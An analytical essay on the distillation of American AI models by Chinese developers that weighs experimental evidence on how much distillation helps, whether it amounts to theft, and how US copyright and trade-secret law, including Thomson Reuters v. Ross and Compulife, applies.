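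Lambert expected those 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He was probably right, because in many of them Claude marked answers or reworded politically sensitive ones rather than supplying worked solutions. But Anthropic has since attributed 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and Lambert's judgement doesn't apply to those.

### Why a little data can matter

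A model gets most of its general knowledge from the first and longest stage of training, on trillions of tokens of text. Later training teaches it to use that knowledge, for instance by working through a problem in steps and checking the result. This training takes far fewer examples. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model. That is less than 0.03% of V3's training data.

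Good examples also help reinforcement learning get started, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts at each problem. Its chance of at least one success per problem is 0.16%, so there is almost never anything to reward. If some worked solutions from a stronger model raise its success rate to 5% per attempt, that chance rises to 56%, and the model can improve from there by trial and error.

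*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, by a Zyphra developer, agrees that such examples help but argues that companies can do without them. A company can have its own model attempt each problem many times, train it on the correct answers, and repeat. This takes more computing power, but in the developer's experience, a lack of early successes rarely holds reinforcement learning back. Building a wide range of training tasks that the model can't cheat on is harder, and a company has to do that for itself.

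DeepSeek did something close to this in 2025, when it trained R1-Zero from V3's base using reinforcement learning alone, without any worked reasoning examples. R1-Zero learned to reason well, although its training was less efficient and its behaviour a little odd. This is good evidence that a company doesn't need to buy or extract another model's reasoning traces. The Zyphra developer treats it as proof that distillation is optional, but V3's base was trained on web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero wasn't entirely free of American outputs.

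### What experiments have found

Researchers used to think that this kind of imitation was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. At first, human raters often judged the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's. Closer testing showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but little of its factual accuracy, and had improved only on tasks that the training data covered well. The paper concluded that open developers would do better to build stronger base models.

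The students in that experiment had at most 13 billion parameters, or weights, while K3 has 2.8 trillion, so today's students have far more knowledge of their own. The data sets have grown too. If an exchange averages 5,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contain more than 400 times as many tokens as the largest data set of 2023. The data now often includes reasoning traces, and in mathematics and programming a developer can check the answers automatically and discard the wrong ones.

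DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show how much distillation can achieve. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's answers, and one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone. The table gives their scores on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition; MATH, an easier set of mathematics problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The second column counts only the parameters each model uses per token.

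| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning alone | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

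The two 32-billion-parameter students provide a small-scale version of the missing comparison. The distilled one outscored the one trained with reinforcement learning by about 26 points on AIME, 7 on GPQA and 3 on MATH, so how much distillation appears to matter depends heavily on the benchmark. The smaller students also fell well short of R1 on AIME and GPQA, so there are limits to how much ability a small model can gain through distillation.

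Distillation may help the largest Chinese models less than it helped the small models in these results. The small models learned from much stronger ones, whereas K3 already scores close to its alleged teachers on many tests.

A model trained only to copy another's text also misses much of what it could learn from that model. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 describes an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 55.0% on AIME after imitating a larger Qwen model's answers. The score rose to 74.4% when the larger model gave feedback on the student's own attempts. This took about a tenth of the computing time that reinforcement learning needed. The method used the larger model's token probabilities, so a company distilling Claude through an API couldn't copy it exactly.

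Anthropic tested how much access to full reasoning traces helps a student model, and published the results in October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A student trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%, solving 43 fewer problems.

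Both students learned from Claude, so the difference between their scores measures how much full traces add over summaries, not how much distillation adds overall. Estimating the overall benefit requires knowing how the same student would score without any help from Claude. If it would have scored 50%, full traces added about 30 points and summaries about 22, so hiding the traces would remove less than a third of the benefit. If it would have scored 70%, full traces added about 10 points and summaries only 2, so hiding the traces would remove most of it.

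The choice of benchmark is another weakness. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reported that some of the benchmark's tests are faulty and that its material has leaked into models' training data. A teacher that has memorized a solution might pass on more of it in a full trace than in a summary, which would widen the difference between the students.

OpenAI obtained a similar result on other tasks, which makes it less likely that the benchmark fully explains the earlier result. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises the experiment, which used programming and defensive security tasks. Student models trained on exact traces again did better than those trained on summaries, and they stayed ahead after a little reinforcement learning. Chinese developers use far more reinforcement learning, which could shrink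 the advantage. Both companies were also arguing for hiding traces, so they had a reason to publish results that supported doing so.

### What happened when access tightened

In its October post, Anthropic said that early evidence suggested its new defences had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If Chinese models depend heavily on that data, their progress should have slowed soon afterwards. The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is some sign that it did. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.AI had planned to release the model in November 2026, but it hadn't by the 26th. One of them partly blamed safeguards against distillation and said that Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year, as The Business Times relayed.

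This is the closest thing to a natural experiment so far, and it suggests a modest effect. The delay from November to the end of December is about a month, and the safeguards caused only part of it. GLM-5.5 is also much larger than Z.AI's current models, with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.AI managed to release on 23 November.

Chip shortages make the delay harder to interpret. A new American rule limiting Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been almost finished. The rule can't explain much of the delay before then, but the same source said it could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*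 (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K3.

The distillers also haven't lost all access to American models. Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to a Reuters report described in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Z.AI may also still be using data that it collected earlier. Losing Claude and GPT could therefore delay the distillers by more than a month, but this will become clear only if other companies also shut them out and the old data becomes outdated.

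### The main reason, or one of several?

An anonymous American official told Reuters in November that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two anonymous people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The official had a crackdown to justify, and people close to Chinese developers have reason to play distillation down. The rest of the evidence, however, fits the second account better.

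Part of that evidence comes from American companies that have trained Chinese models further. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition gave more reinforcement learning to Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which had already had a lot. The model's score on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, rose from 30.1% to 42.3%, closing about three quarters of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. Pan and colleagues also credit better data, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result shows how much a model can improve after a Chinese company has finished training it, and how much its performance depends on a company's own training.

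Lambert similarly wrote in February that he wouldn't call distillation "a crucial factor" in the later training of Chinese models. By the summer, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he thought it was "becoming less impactful", because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to help most when a company enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as research-level physics. He also points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo struggled to improve their student models by switching to the most powerful teachers available.

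CNAS replies that successful companies in a competitive market wouldn't go to such lengths if they gained nothing from it. It also notes that China's industry for buying training data from human experts is underdeveloped, and suggests that Chinese companies depend on distillation instead. The companies' effort does imply that the data is worth more to them than it costs, but API access is cheap compared with training a frontier model, so the benefit needn't be very large. And China has plenty of experts; the Zyphra developer thinks its companies haven't hired them on a large scale because distillation is cheaper. If so, losing access to American models would raise their costs and slow them down for a while, but they could replace much of the data.

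In a memo of 23 April, quoted by Lebovic (2026) in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, the White House said that distilled models don't match the original's full performance and only appear to on selected benchmarks. If that is true, part of the narrowing that the official attributed to distillation isn't real. Lebovic thinks the memo was already out of date, and offers the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. A distilled model that beats the original at something must have gained part of that skill elsewhere, either from its own training or from distilling another model.

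Epoch AI's estimate falls between these positions. Besides the R1 experiments, it relies on Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo's method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's effect in that case. Epoch AI also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5 mini's only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

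Some of these cases measure savings in data and others savings in parameters, and Epoch AI calls its conclusion a weak guess. If distillation did make computing power go three times as far, a company with a tenth of a rival's computing power would perform as if it had about 30%. That would help considerably, but the company would still be well behind unless it also had good engineers, good data and more chips.

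## Is training on a rival's outputs theft in the ordinary sense?

Training on a rival's outputs usually isn't theft in the ordinary sense. A company that does this against the rival's wishes has normally broken a promise, and if it used false accounts, it has also lied to get access. Both are wrong, but most people wouldn't call either one theft unless the lie got the company something it didn't pay for or something the rival was keeping secret.

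The choice of word affects what a rule should target. If learning from the outputs is the theft, a rule should forbid the learning, but if the wrong lies in the false accounts, it should target those and leave the technique alone. In *When Stealing Isn't Stealing* (2012), the law professor Stuart Green argued that the name of a crime shapes how people stigmatise and punish it. He was writing about illegal music downloads, which he thought were better described by ideas such as unauthorised use, trespass and misappropriation than as stealing.

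The argument that distillation is theft has four premises:

1. Theft is taking someone's property without their consent.
2. A model's outputs, or the abilities behind them, are its developer's property.
3. A distiller takes them.
4. The developer did not consent.

The definition is close enough to ordinary usage, although Green's *Thirteen Ways to Steal a Bicycle* (2012) treats it as an open question what counts as stealing information. The other three premises are harder to defend.

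### Who owns the answers?

Providers' terms usually give customers whatever rights the provider has in the answers they receive, but forbid them to train competing models on those answers. This makes it hard to call the training theft, because the provider has given the customer its rights in the answers. A provider could transfer those rights only on condition that the customer obeys the terms, so that a distiller never owned the answers, but then a customer who broke any other term would also be a thief.

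The argument for theft is stronger if the property is the model's abilities. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey, lists a model's "capability profiles" alongside its weights among the assets that need protecting. Whether a developer can morally own those abilities depends on why anyone should own intellectual work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* describes three kinds of justification: personality-based, Lockean and utilitarian. The personality-based kind treats a work as an extension of its creator's self, which doesn't fit a commercial product built by a large company very well.

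On Locke's view, people own their labour, and so come to own what they make by working on unowned things, as long as they leave enough, and as good, for others. AI developers put a great deal of labour into their models, which gives them a good claim to the weights but a poor one to the models' abilities. If a company owned the ability to debug software, nobody else could have it, and that would not leave enough for others. At most, the company could have a right to stop others from acquiring the ability by copying its model. A distiller can also appeal to Locke, because it wrote the prompts, sorted the answers and trained the student model. Much of the developer's raw material was other people's writing, so on Locke's view those people have a claim too.

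The utilitarian argument for giving creators exclusive rights is that too few people will fund expensive work if others can copy it cheaply. If distillation discourages investment enough, this could be a good reason to create a property right in a model's outputs or abilities, but it wouldn't show that anyone has already violated such a right.

### Does the distiller take anything?

The usual objection to calling this theft is that copying leaves the owner with the original. *Intellectual Property and Information Control* quotes Thomas Jefferson's comparison of ideas to candles, in which someone who lights a taper from Jefferson's "receives light without darkening me". Claude can answer questions just as well after 151 million exchanges with Alibaba as before.

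Training on a rival's outputs could be theft even though the rival keeps its model. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the developer with a working model, and most people would still call that theft. Stern (2024), in the Notre Dame Law Review, argues that one person's use of information can interfere with another's, and gives trademarks, privacy and cryptocurrency as examples. Copying a secret can end the secrecy that made it valuable, even if the owner still has the information. Similarly, a developer with the only model that can do something loses an advantage when a rival catches up.

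But a developer can lose an advantage without being robbed, just as a new bakery can ruin the one across the street without stealing anything. To show that the distiller took the advantage rather than eroded it through competition, the developer has to show that it had a right to keep the advantage, which is the ownership premise again.

It is also hard to say what has moved from one company to the other. The law firm Fenwick, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, expects the argument that a student model is a copy of its teacher to face significant legal challenges. Google nevertheless calls distillation a form of "IP theft". *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the legal question, describes this as somewhat ironic, because the distillers had access only to the model's outputs, not its code or weights.

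A distiller might literally take something in one case, when the teacher model repeats training data it has memorised. Models sometimes memorise their training data, and *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher able to recite its own data will expose any student to it. Suppose a company pays mathematicians to write 10,000 problems with solutions, and its model repeats 50 of them word for word to a distiller. The distiller now has copies of 50 documents that the company never put on sale. It has taken those documents, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the millions of answers the model composed afresh.

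Ordinary people's views are relevant here because the question is about the ordinary sense of "theft". Green and the psychologist Matthew Kugler found that lay people sharply distinguish file sharing from theft, even when the value is the same. In an interview for the Carnegie Council, Christian Barry asked Green why such intuitions should determine the law. Even if they shouldn't, they are good evidence of what a word means. They are weaker evidence about distillation, because people may judge a company with 25,000 fake accounts more harshly than a teenager downloading songs.

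### What did the developer agree to?

In most cases the developer agreed to answer the rival's prompts and took payment for it, but refused to let the rival train a model on the answers.

Suppose a cooking school makes its pupils promise not to open a restaurant in the same town, and one of them does. The pupil has broken a promise and may owe the school compensation, but nobody would say the pupil stole the lessons. Sokhansanj argues that if every breach of a provider's terms counts as theft, the concept has no limit. Legal Layer, in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, similarly argues that what matters is how a company got the outputs and whether it was allowed to hold them for training.

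False accounts greatly strengthen the claim that the developer did not consent. Anthropic does not sell Claude to companies in China, so it never knowingly agreed to deal with the ones it accuses of distillation. Any good case for the word "theft" has to start with this deception or with a failure to pay.

### Unpaid services, free rides and false names

People can steal services as well as objects, for instance by riding a train without a ticket. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Suppose ten engineers share a subscription that costs $200 a month and use $900 worth of computing in that time. The provider has lost $700 that it never agreed to give away, and it is fair to call that theft.

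But this theft amounts to $700, however valuable the student model turns out to be, and it would be the same if the engineers had used the subscription for something other than training a model. A distiller who pays the full API price for every token has stolen no service, even under a false name. This version of the charge therefore doesn't show that distillation itself is theft.

The companies seem to resent something closer to free-riding than theft. According to Legal Layer, OpenAI told Congress in February that a rival was free-riding on models OpenAI had spent billions to build. Anthropic complained in its February post, quoted in Variant's *License to Distill*, that distillers acquire abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* doubts that distillation infringes copyright but acknowledges the emotional force of this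 complaint.

Benefiting from someone else's spending isn't wrong in itself, however. A person who watches a fireworks display from outside the fence hasn't stolen it. A law firm may earn millions with Claude's help, yet it pays the same price per token as anyone else. The complaint against distillers must therefore be that they use the benefit to undercut the company that bore the cost. Under one principle of fairness, people who accept the benefits of a joint effort should bear a share of its burdens, but a paying distiller can answer that it paid the price the developer set. Sokhansanj adds that AI developers have themselves benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data.

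In slides on distillation, the scholar Guan asks separately whether distillers copy without permission, whether they free-ride and whether they undermine incentives. The distinction is useful because a start-up that distils openly saves the same research costs as one that hides it, so if free-riding is the wrong, being open doesn't lessen it. Free-riding is not theft in the ordinary sense, because a free-rider can gain without taking anything from anyone. How unfair it is depends on how much the distiller saves, which nobody has measured well.

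The best argument for the theft view is based on fraud, but not all fraud is theft. A 17-year-old who uses a fake ID to buy beer, and pays for it, has done something wrong but hasn't stolen the beer. If the teenager pays with a forged banknote, most people would say the beer was stolen. The shopkeeper agrees to the sale only because of a lie in both cases, but loses money only in the second. A Chinese company that pays for Claude through a reseller is more like the teenager who pays with real money.

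Suppose someone poses as a health inspector and photographs a restaurant's secret recipe. Most people would call this stealing the recipe, even though the restaurant still has it and has lost no money yet. The impostor lied to get something that was never for sale. The closest equivalent in distillation is using deceptive prompts to extract a model's hidden reasoning traces. If distillers have obtained full traces this way, which is disputed, "theft" is a reasonable word for it.

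By the fraud argument, using a false account is wrong whatever the purpose. The argument applies even to a student in Shanghai who gets homework help from Claude through a reseller, although the lie is much smaller. It doesn't apply to a company that distils under its own name.

### Six cases

The three arguments give different verdicts on different ways of learning from a rival's model:

| Case | Unpaid service? | Free-riding? | Access by deceit? | What matters most |
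|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open, paying customer trains a rival model | No | Yes | No | The broken promise |
| The same customer uses false accounts | Only if it underpays | Yes | Yes | The deceit |
| A company buys logs of other people's chats | Usually not | Yes | Depends on the seller | How the seller got the logs, and whether the people in them agreed |
| A developer's web data happens to contain AI text | No | Slightly | No | The developer didn't choose to copy anyone |
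| A company distils a permissively licensed open-weight model | No | Yes, by invitation | No | The owner's permission |
| A thief copies a closed model's weights | No | Yes | Usually, or by breaking in | Taking what the owner kept private |

Only the theft of a model's weights is theft without qualification. The developer made the weights, kept them locked up and offered them to nobody, whereas a distiller who trains on ordinary answers gets something the developer sells to the public. This distinction is better than saying that the distiller leaves the developer with the original, because a weight thief does that too.

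The chat logs are the hardest case. If SenseTime bought them, as Anthropic says, it may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, and so may not have broken any promise. If people sold their own conversations, the buyer has done little wrong beyond free-riding. If a reseller secretly recorded its customers, they have a stronger complaint than Anthropic, since the conversations may contain their private business. A buyer who knows about the recording, or deliberately avoids finding out, shares the blame, much like someone who buys a suspiciously cheap bicycle.

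A developer who collects AI text by accident has done nothing wrong, but one who searches for pages full of Claude's answers to avoid agreeing to Anthropic's terms is more like someone who buys logs.

If Moonshot distilled OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, as the agencies' advisory says, it did OpenAI no wrong, because the model's licence allows it. Some other open licences come with conditions. *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion among open-source developers, considers whether such conditions can bind a model that has learned only from outputs, and finds the law uncertain. Even if they can, ignoring them would break the terms of a gift, which again is more like breaking a promise than stealing.

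### Did the accusers do the same thing first?

When Anthropic made its accusations in February, many people replied that it had built Claude from other people's work without asking. According to Sify's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI of Stealing*, Musk wrote that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Futurism's *Pointing Fingers* accused Google of the same hypocrisy. AI companies defend their training as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Before Anthropic's accusations, Willems (2025) had argued in *The Fair Use Paradox* that the stronger this defence is, the weaker the companies' complaint about distillation becomes.

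Bartz v. Anthropic, the lawsuit behind Musk's remark, helps show how much of the objection is right. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) treated how Anthropic got its books and what it did with them as separate questions. The company had downloaded over seven million copies from pirate sites. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

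Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use. He wrote that authors cannot stop anyone from using their works "for training or learning as such", although people may have to pay for a copy. He also allowed the printed books to be scanned. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the library of pirated copies, and he called the downloading "theft", even though the authors still had their books. In his view, each pirated copy had displaced a sale.

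Anthropic settled before the trial on the pirated copies, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The authors gave up their claims over past copying, but not any claims about Claude's outputs or about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Three later appeals, two over lawyers' fees and one by a class member, could delay payment (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). A judge has therefore supported Musk's word "stealing" for the pirated downloads, but not for the training.

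Alsup's distinction applies naturally to distillation. Training on Claude's answers corresponds to training on books, and opening false accounts corresponds to downloading from a pirate site. Anyone who accepts the distinction can object to the false accounts without hypocrisy, but can't call the training theft. The match isn't exact, because the distillers seem to have paid for much of their access, while Anthropic paid nothing for the pirated books but didn't lie to the authors to get them.

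The companies can reply that distilling a rival is a different kind of use from training on books, because a model trained on Claude's answers does the same job as Claude, and a chatbot doesn't do the same job as a novel. Alsup's order gives this reply some support. He wrote that Anthropic's models had learned from books "not to race ahead and replicate or supplant them". He also distinguished an earlier case, which a company lost after using a legal search service to train a competing search tool. A distiller also trains a competing product, so it looks more like that company than like a reader who becomes a novelist.

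This difference is real, but it shows only that distillation competes more directly. Alsup assumed that Claude would help produce an explosion of books competing with the authors' own, but he compared their complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. A company that relies on this reasoning against authors can't easily reject it when the competitor is a student model. The free-riding complaint has the same problem. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without such books, for example by paying staff writers to produce good training text, but at greater cost. Distillers save money in the same way by training on Claude's outputs.

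The companies have a better reply, which is that distillers broke a promise. Someone who buys a second-hand novel hasn't agreed to any limit on learning from it, whereas Claude's customers have accepted terms that forbid training a competitor. This supports an accusation of bad faith rather than theft. It also answers the charge of hypocrisy only with respect to broken terms, and an AI company is still open to that charge if it has ignored a website's terms or evaded its blocks.

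Distillers aren't the only ones who disguise themselves to collect data. DSHR (2026), a blog, compares their proxy accounts with a network of about five million internet addresses that began flooding GNU Savannah, a site for sharing free software, in January 2025. The blog attributes the flood to an AI company. But Ian Kelling of the Free Software Foundation, which runs the site, said he didn't know who was behind it, though he thought the goal was probably to build a training data set. The episode therefore isn't evidence against Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

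Some people think Alsup was wrong and that training on a book without the author's permission is theft. They can consistently say the same about distillation. On that view, some of what the distillers took belongs to the authors, and the accusers can't agree without admitting that they committed theft on an enormous scale themselves. But the accusers' conduct doesn't excuse the distillers' false accounts. The distillers weren't recovering anything for the authors, who get nothing when a second company uses their work.

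## Does intellectual property law protect a model's outputs?

American intellectual property law gives developers almost no rights in the ordinary answers their models write. A developer has a better claim if a rival tricks its model into revealing something hidden, such as full reasoning traces, but American courts haven't yet decided a case like that. Trade secret claims depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model, but copyright claims hardly do, so *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) is only partly right that the legal stakes depend on access.

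### Copyright

A company that sues for copyright infringement must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. A company suing a distiller would have trouble proving ownership, but it could easily prove copying, because the distiller saves the teacher's answers to train on them.

In Thaler v. Perlmutter, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture and named an AI system as its only author. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear his appeal. People can still own works they make with AI's help if they contribute enough themselves. But the US Copyright Office has concluded that prompts alone generally aren't enough, according to Fenwick. The Office also rejected the argument that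 the law should change to counter international competition, including from foreign companies that distil American models.

If a court did find enough creativity in the prompts, the copyright would go to whoever wrote them, which in distillation is the distiller. The developer's staff shaped the model but didn't write any particular answer, and the developer's terms usually transfer any rights it has to the customer. Sokhansanj also objects on policy grounds that copyright in outputs would let AI companies control what people do with text the companies didn't write.

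Even if the developer owned the answers, it would have to show that the student model copied something protected. Copyright covers the wording of a solution but not the method, so a student doesn't infringe copyright by learning from Claude how to find a bug. A student may also memorise some answers word for word, but the American statute doesn't settle whether a model's weights count as a "copy", according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). A German court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics.

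That reasoning would help a developer only with text that people wrote, such as a mathematician's worked solutions or a long system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives its model before each conversation). The developer could sue if a distiller's model reproduced such text. Philipp, in *From Prompt to Clone*, also concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing American law.

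The closest American precedent for training on a rival's product is Thomson Reuters v. Ross. Judge Alsup distinguished that case when he ruled that Anthropic could train on books. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build an AI search engine for lawyers that would compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw's content to it, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*. ROSS then bought about 25,000 training memos from a contractor. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law.

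ROSS trained its system on questions and graded answers drawn from a competitor's product, much as a distiller does. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute and left the rest for trial, as the ABA Journal reported. The Third Circuit upheld that decision on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. It held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS aimed to compete directly and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

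The Thomson Reuters ruling doesn't help Anthropic or OpenAI much, because human editors wrote the headnotes. If a language model had written the same ones unaided, Thomson Reuters would have had no copyright in them, and the judges would never have reached the question of fair use. The ruling would matter more if legislators gave AI outputs copyright, because a distiller who trained a direct competitor would then struggle to claim fair use.

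Even that is uncertain. ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing opinions, and the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. AI companies also have good reason to prefer a narrow reading, because fair use is their main defence in more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright.

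### Patents

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use or sell an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. A developer could patent part of a model's design, but distillation doesn't by itself copy that design. Sokhansanj notes that the frontier companies haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

Google holds an American patent on a version of the original method that Hinton and colleagues described. The patent would be poorly suited for use against the Chinese campaigns, because it concerns matching a teacher's probabilities, which outsiders usually can't see. It also doesn't distinguish between distilling a rival's model and distilling one's own.

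### Trade secrets

Trade secret law suits AI companies better because it protects valuable information whether or not a human wrote it. Under the federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company has to show three things:

1. The information is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.
2. The company took reasonable measures to keep it secret.
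3. The defendant acquired it by improper means, or used or disclosed it without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from such means or from a breach of confidence.

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage. They don't include discovering the information independently or reverse engineering a product, which means examining or testing it to learn how it works.

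Sokhansanj argues that a model's ordinary answers fail the secrecy test because anyone with an account can get them. The model's weights pass easily, but a distiller never obtains them. The developer therefore has to argue that a large enough collection of answers reveals a secret that no single answer does. One American appeals court has accepted a similar argument in a life insurance case.

### Compulife v. Newman

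Compulife, a software company, keeps an encrypted database of life-insurance rates but lets anyone look up free quotes on a website. Some competitors hired a hacker, whose bot requested every possible quote for one ZIP code in New York and one in Florida. The bot collected more than 43 million quotes in four days, and the competitors used them on their own websites.

A trial judge rejected Compulife's claim because anyone could get the individual quotes. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit sent the case back for a new decision. The judges reasoned that taking enough public quotes must at some point amount to taking the database. They also thought that using a bot to collect more quotes than any human could might be an improper means, even though the website was open to everyone.

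They based this on duPont v. Christopher, a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a chemical plant and took pictures that could have revealed a secret process. The photographers argued that they had broken no law, but the court held that their method was improper.

Compulife won the second trial, and in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2024) the Eleventh Circuit upheld an award of about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages. Sokhansanj mentions only that the court let the claim proceed, which understates the precedent.

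Legal Layer uses the case to make the best published argument against Sokhansanj's view that current law is a poor fit for calling distillation theft. On this argument, scale and method turned lawful single requests into misappropriation, and a court could see 16 million exchanges through disguised accounts in the same way. The comparison is close in some respects:

| | Compulife | Distillation of Claude, as Anthropic describes it |
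|---|---|---|
| What the owner kept secret | An encrypted database | The weights and full reasoning traces |
| What outsiders could get | Single quotes, free and without limit | Single answers, for a fee and under contract |
| How much the rival collected | 3 million to 43.5 million quotes | 151 million exchanges in the largest campaign |
| How the rival collected it | A bot, using commands copied from Compulife's code | False accounts and proxy resellers |
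| What the rival ended up with | Part of the database | A new model that has learned from Claude's answers |

Anthropic's position is stronger than Compulife's in two ways. First, Compulife set no limit on how many quotes a visitor could request, whereas Anthropic bans Chinese companies, forbids using its models' outputs to train competing ones, and closes accounts it catches breaking these rules. Second, using false names is closer to the statute's "misrepresentation" than using a bot is. In another part of the case, one of the competitors got access by giving the impression that he worked for licensed customers, and the judges thought this could plausibly count as improper.

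The last row of the table is the main obstacle. Compulife's database existed before the bot copied from it, and each quote revealed a piece of it. Claude composes each answer on request, so it has no stored set of answers for a distiller to copy. Anthropic could reply that the secret is the way Claude turns prompts into answers, and that every exchange reveals a little of it. But turning prompts into answers is also the service Anthropic sells. A court would then have to decide how much of this secret a rival had taken.

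Legal Layer admits that Compulife is "not a clean fit". In the 2024 ruling, the judges stressed that the competitors had copied the order of Compulife's code and couldn't have collected the quotes without doing so. They also wrote that scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, may be perfectly legitimate. The court's rulings bind federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are headquartered in California.

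Compulife's competitors never argued that they had reverse-engineered anything, so the judges didn't consider that defence. A distiller would certainly raise it, because reverse engineering and distillation can both be fairly described as sending a product test inputs and studying the outputs.

The defence works best for a start-up that uses an account in its own name. According to the comments to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which most state trade secret laws are based, reverse engineering is lawful only if the person acquired the product fairly and honestly, for instance by buying it on the open market. A company that uses thousands of false accounts hasn't done that. But the deception satisfies only the third element. If the answers were never secret, a distiller who lied to get them still hasn't taken a trade secret.

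Legal Layer's argument might be enough to stop a court from dismissing a claim against a covert distiller, but to win, a developer would need judges to extend Compulife from a hidden database to a model's general behaviour. McCarthy, in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, criticised the 2020 Compulife decision for expanding scrapers' liability. AI companies collect much of their own training data with bots that read far more web pages than any human could, so a rule that treated mass collection as improper in itself could be used against them.

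### Hidden reasoning and system prompts

Full reasoning traces are easier to protect as trade secrets than ordinary answers. Providers withhold them, and in Anthropic's experiment a student model learned more from full traces than from summaries, which would help show that the traces have commercial value. A distiller who got past the provider's restrictions couldn't simply blame weak security. In the 2020 Compulife ruling, the judges wrote that if an owner's precautions were reasonable, "it doesn't matter that the defendant found a way to circumvent them."

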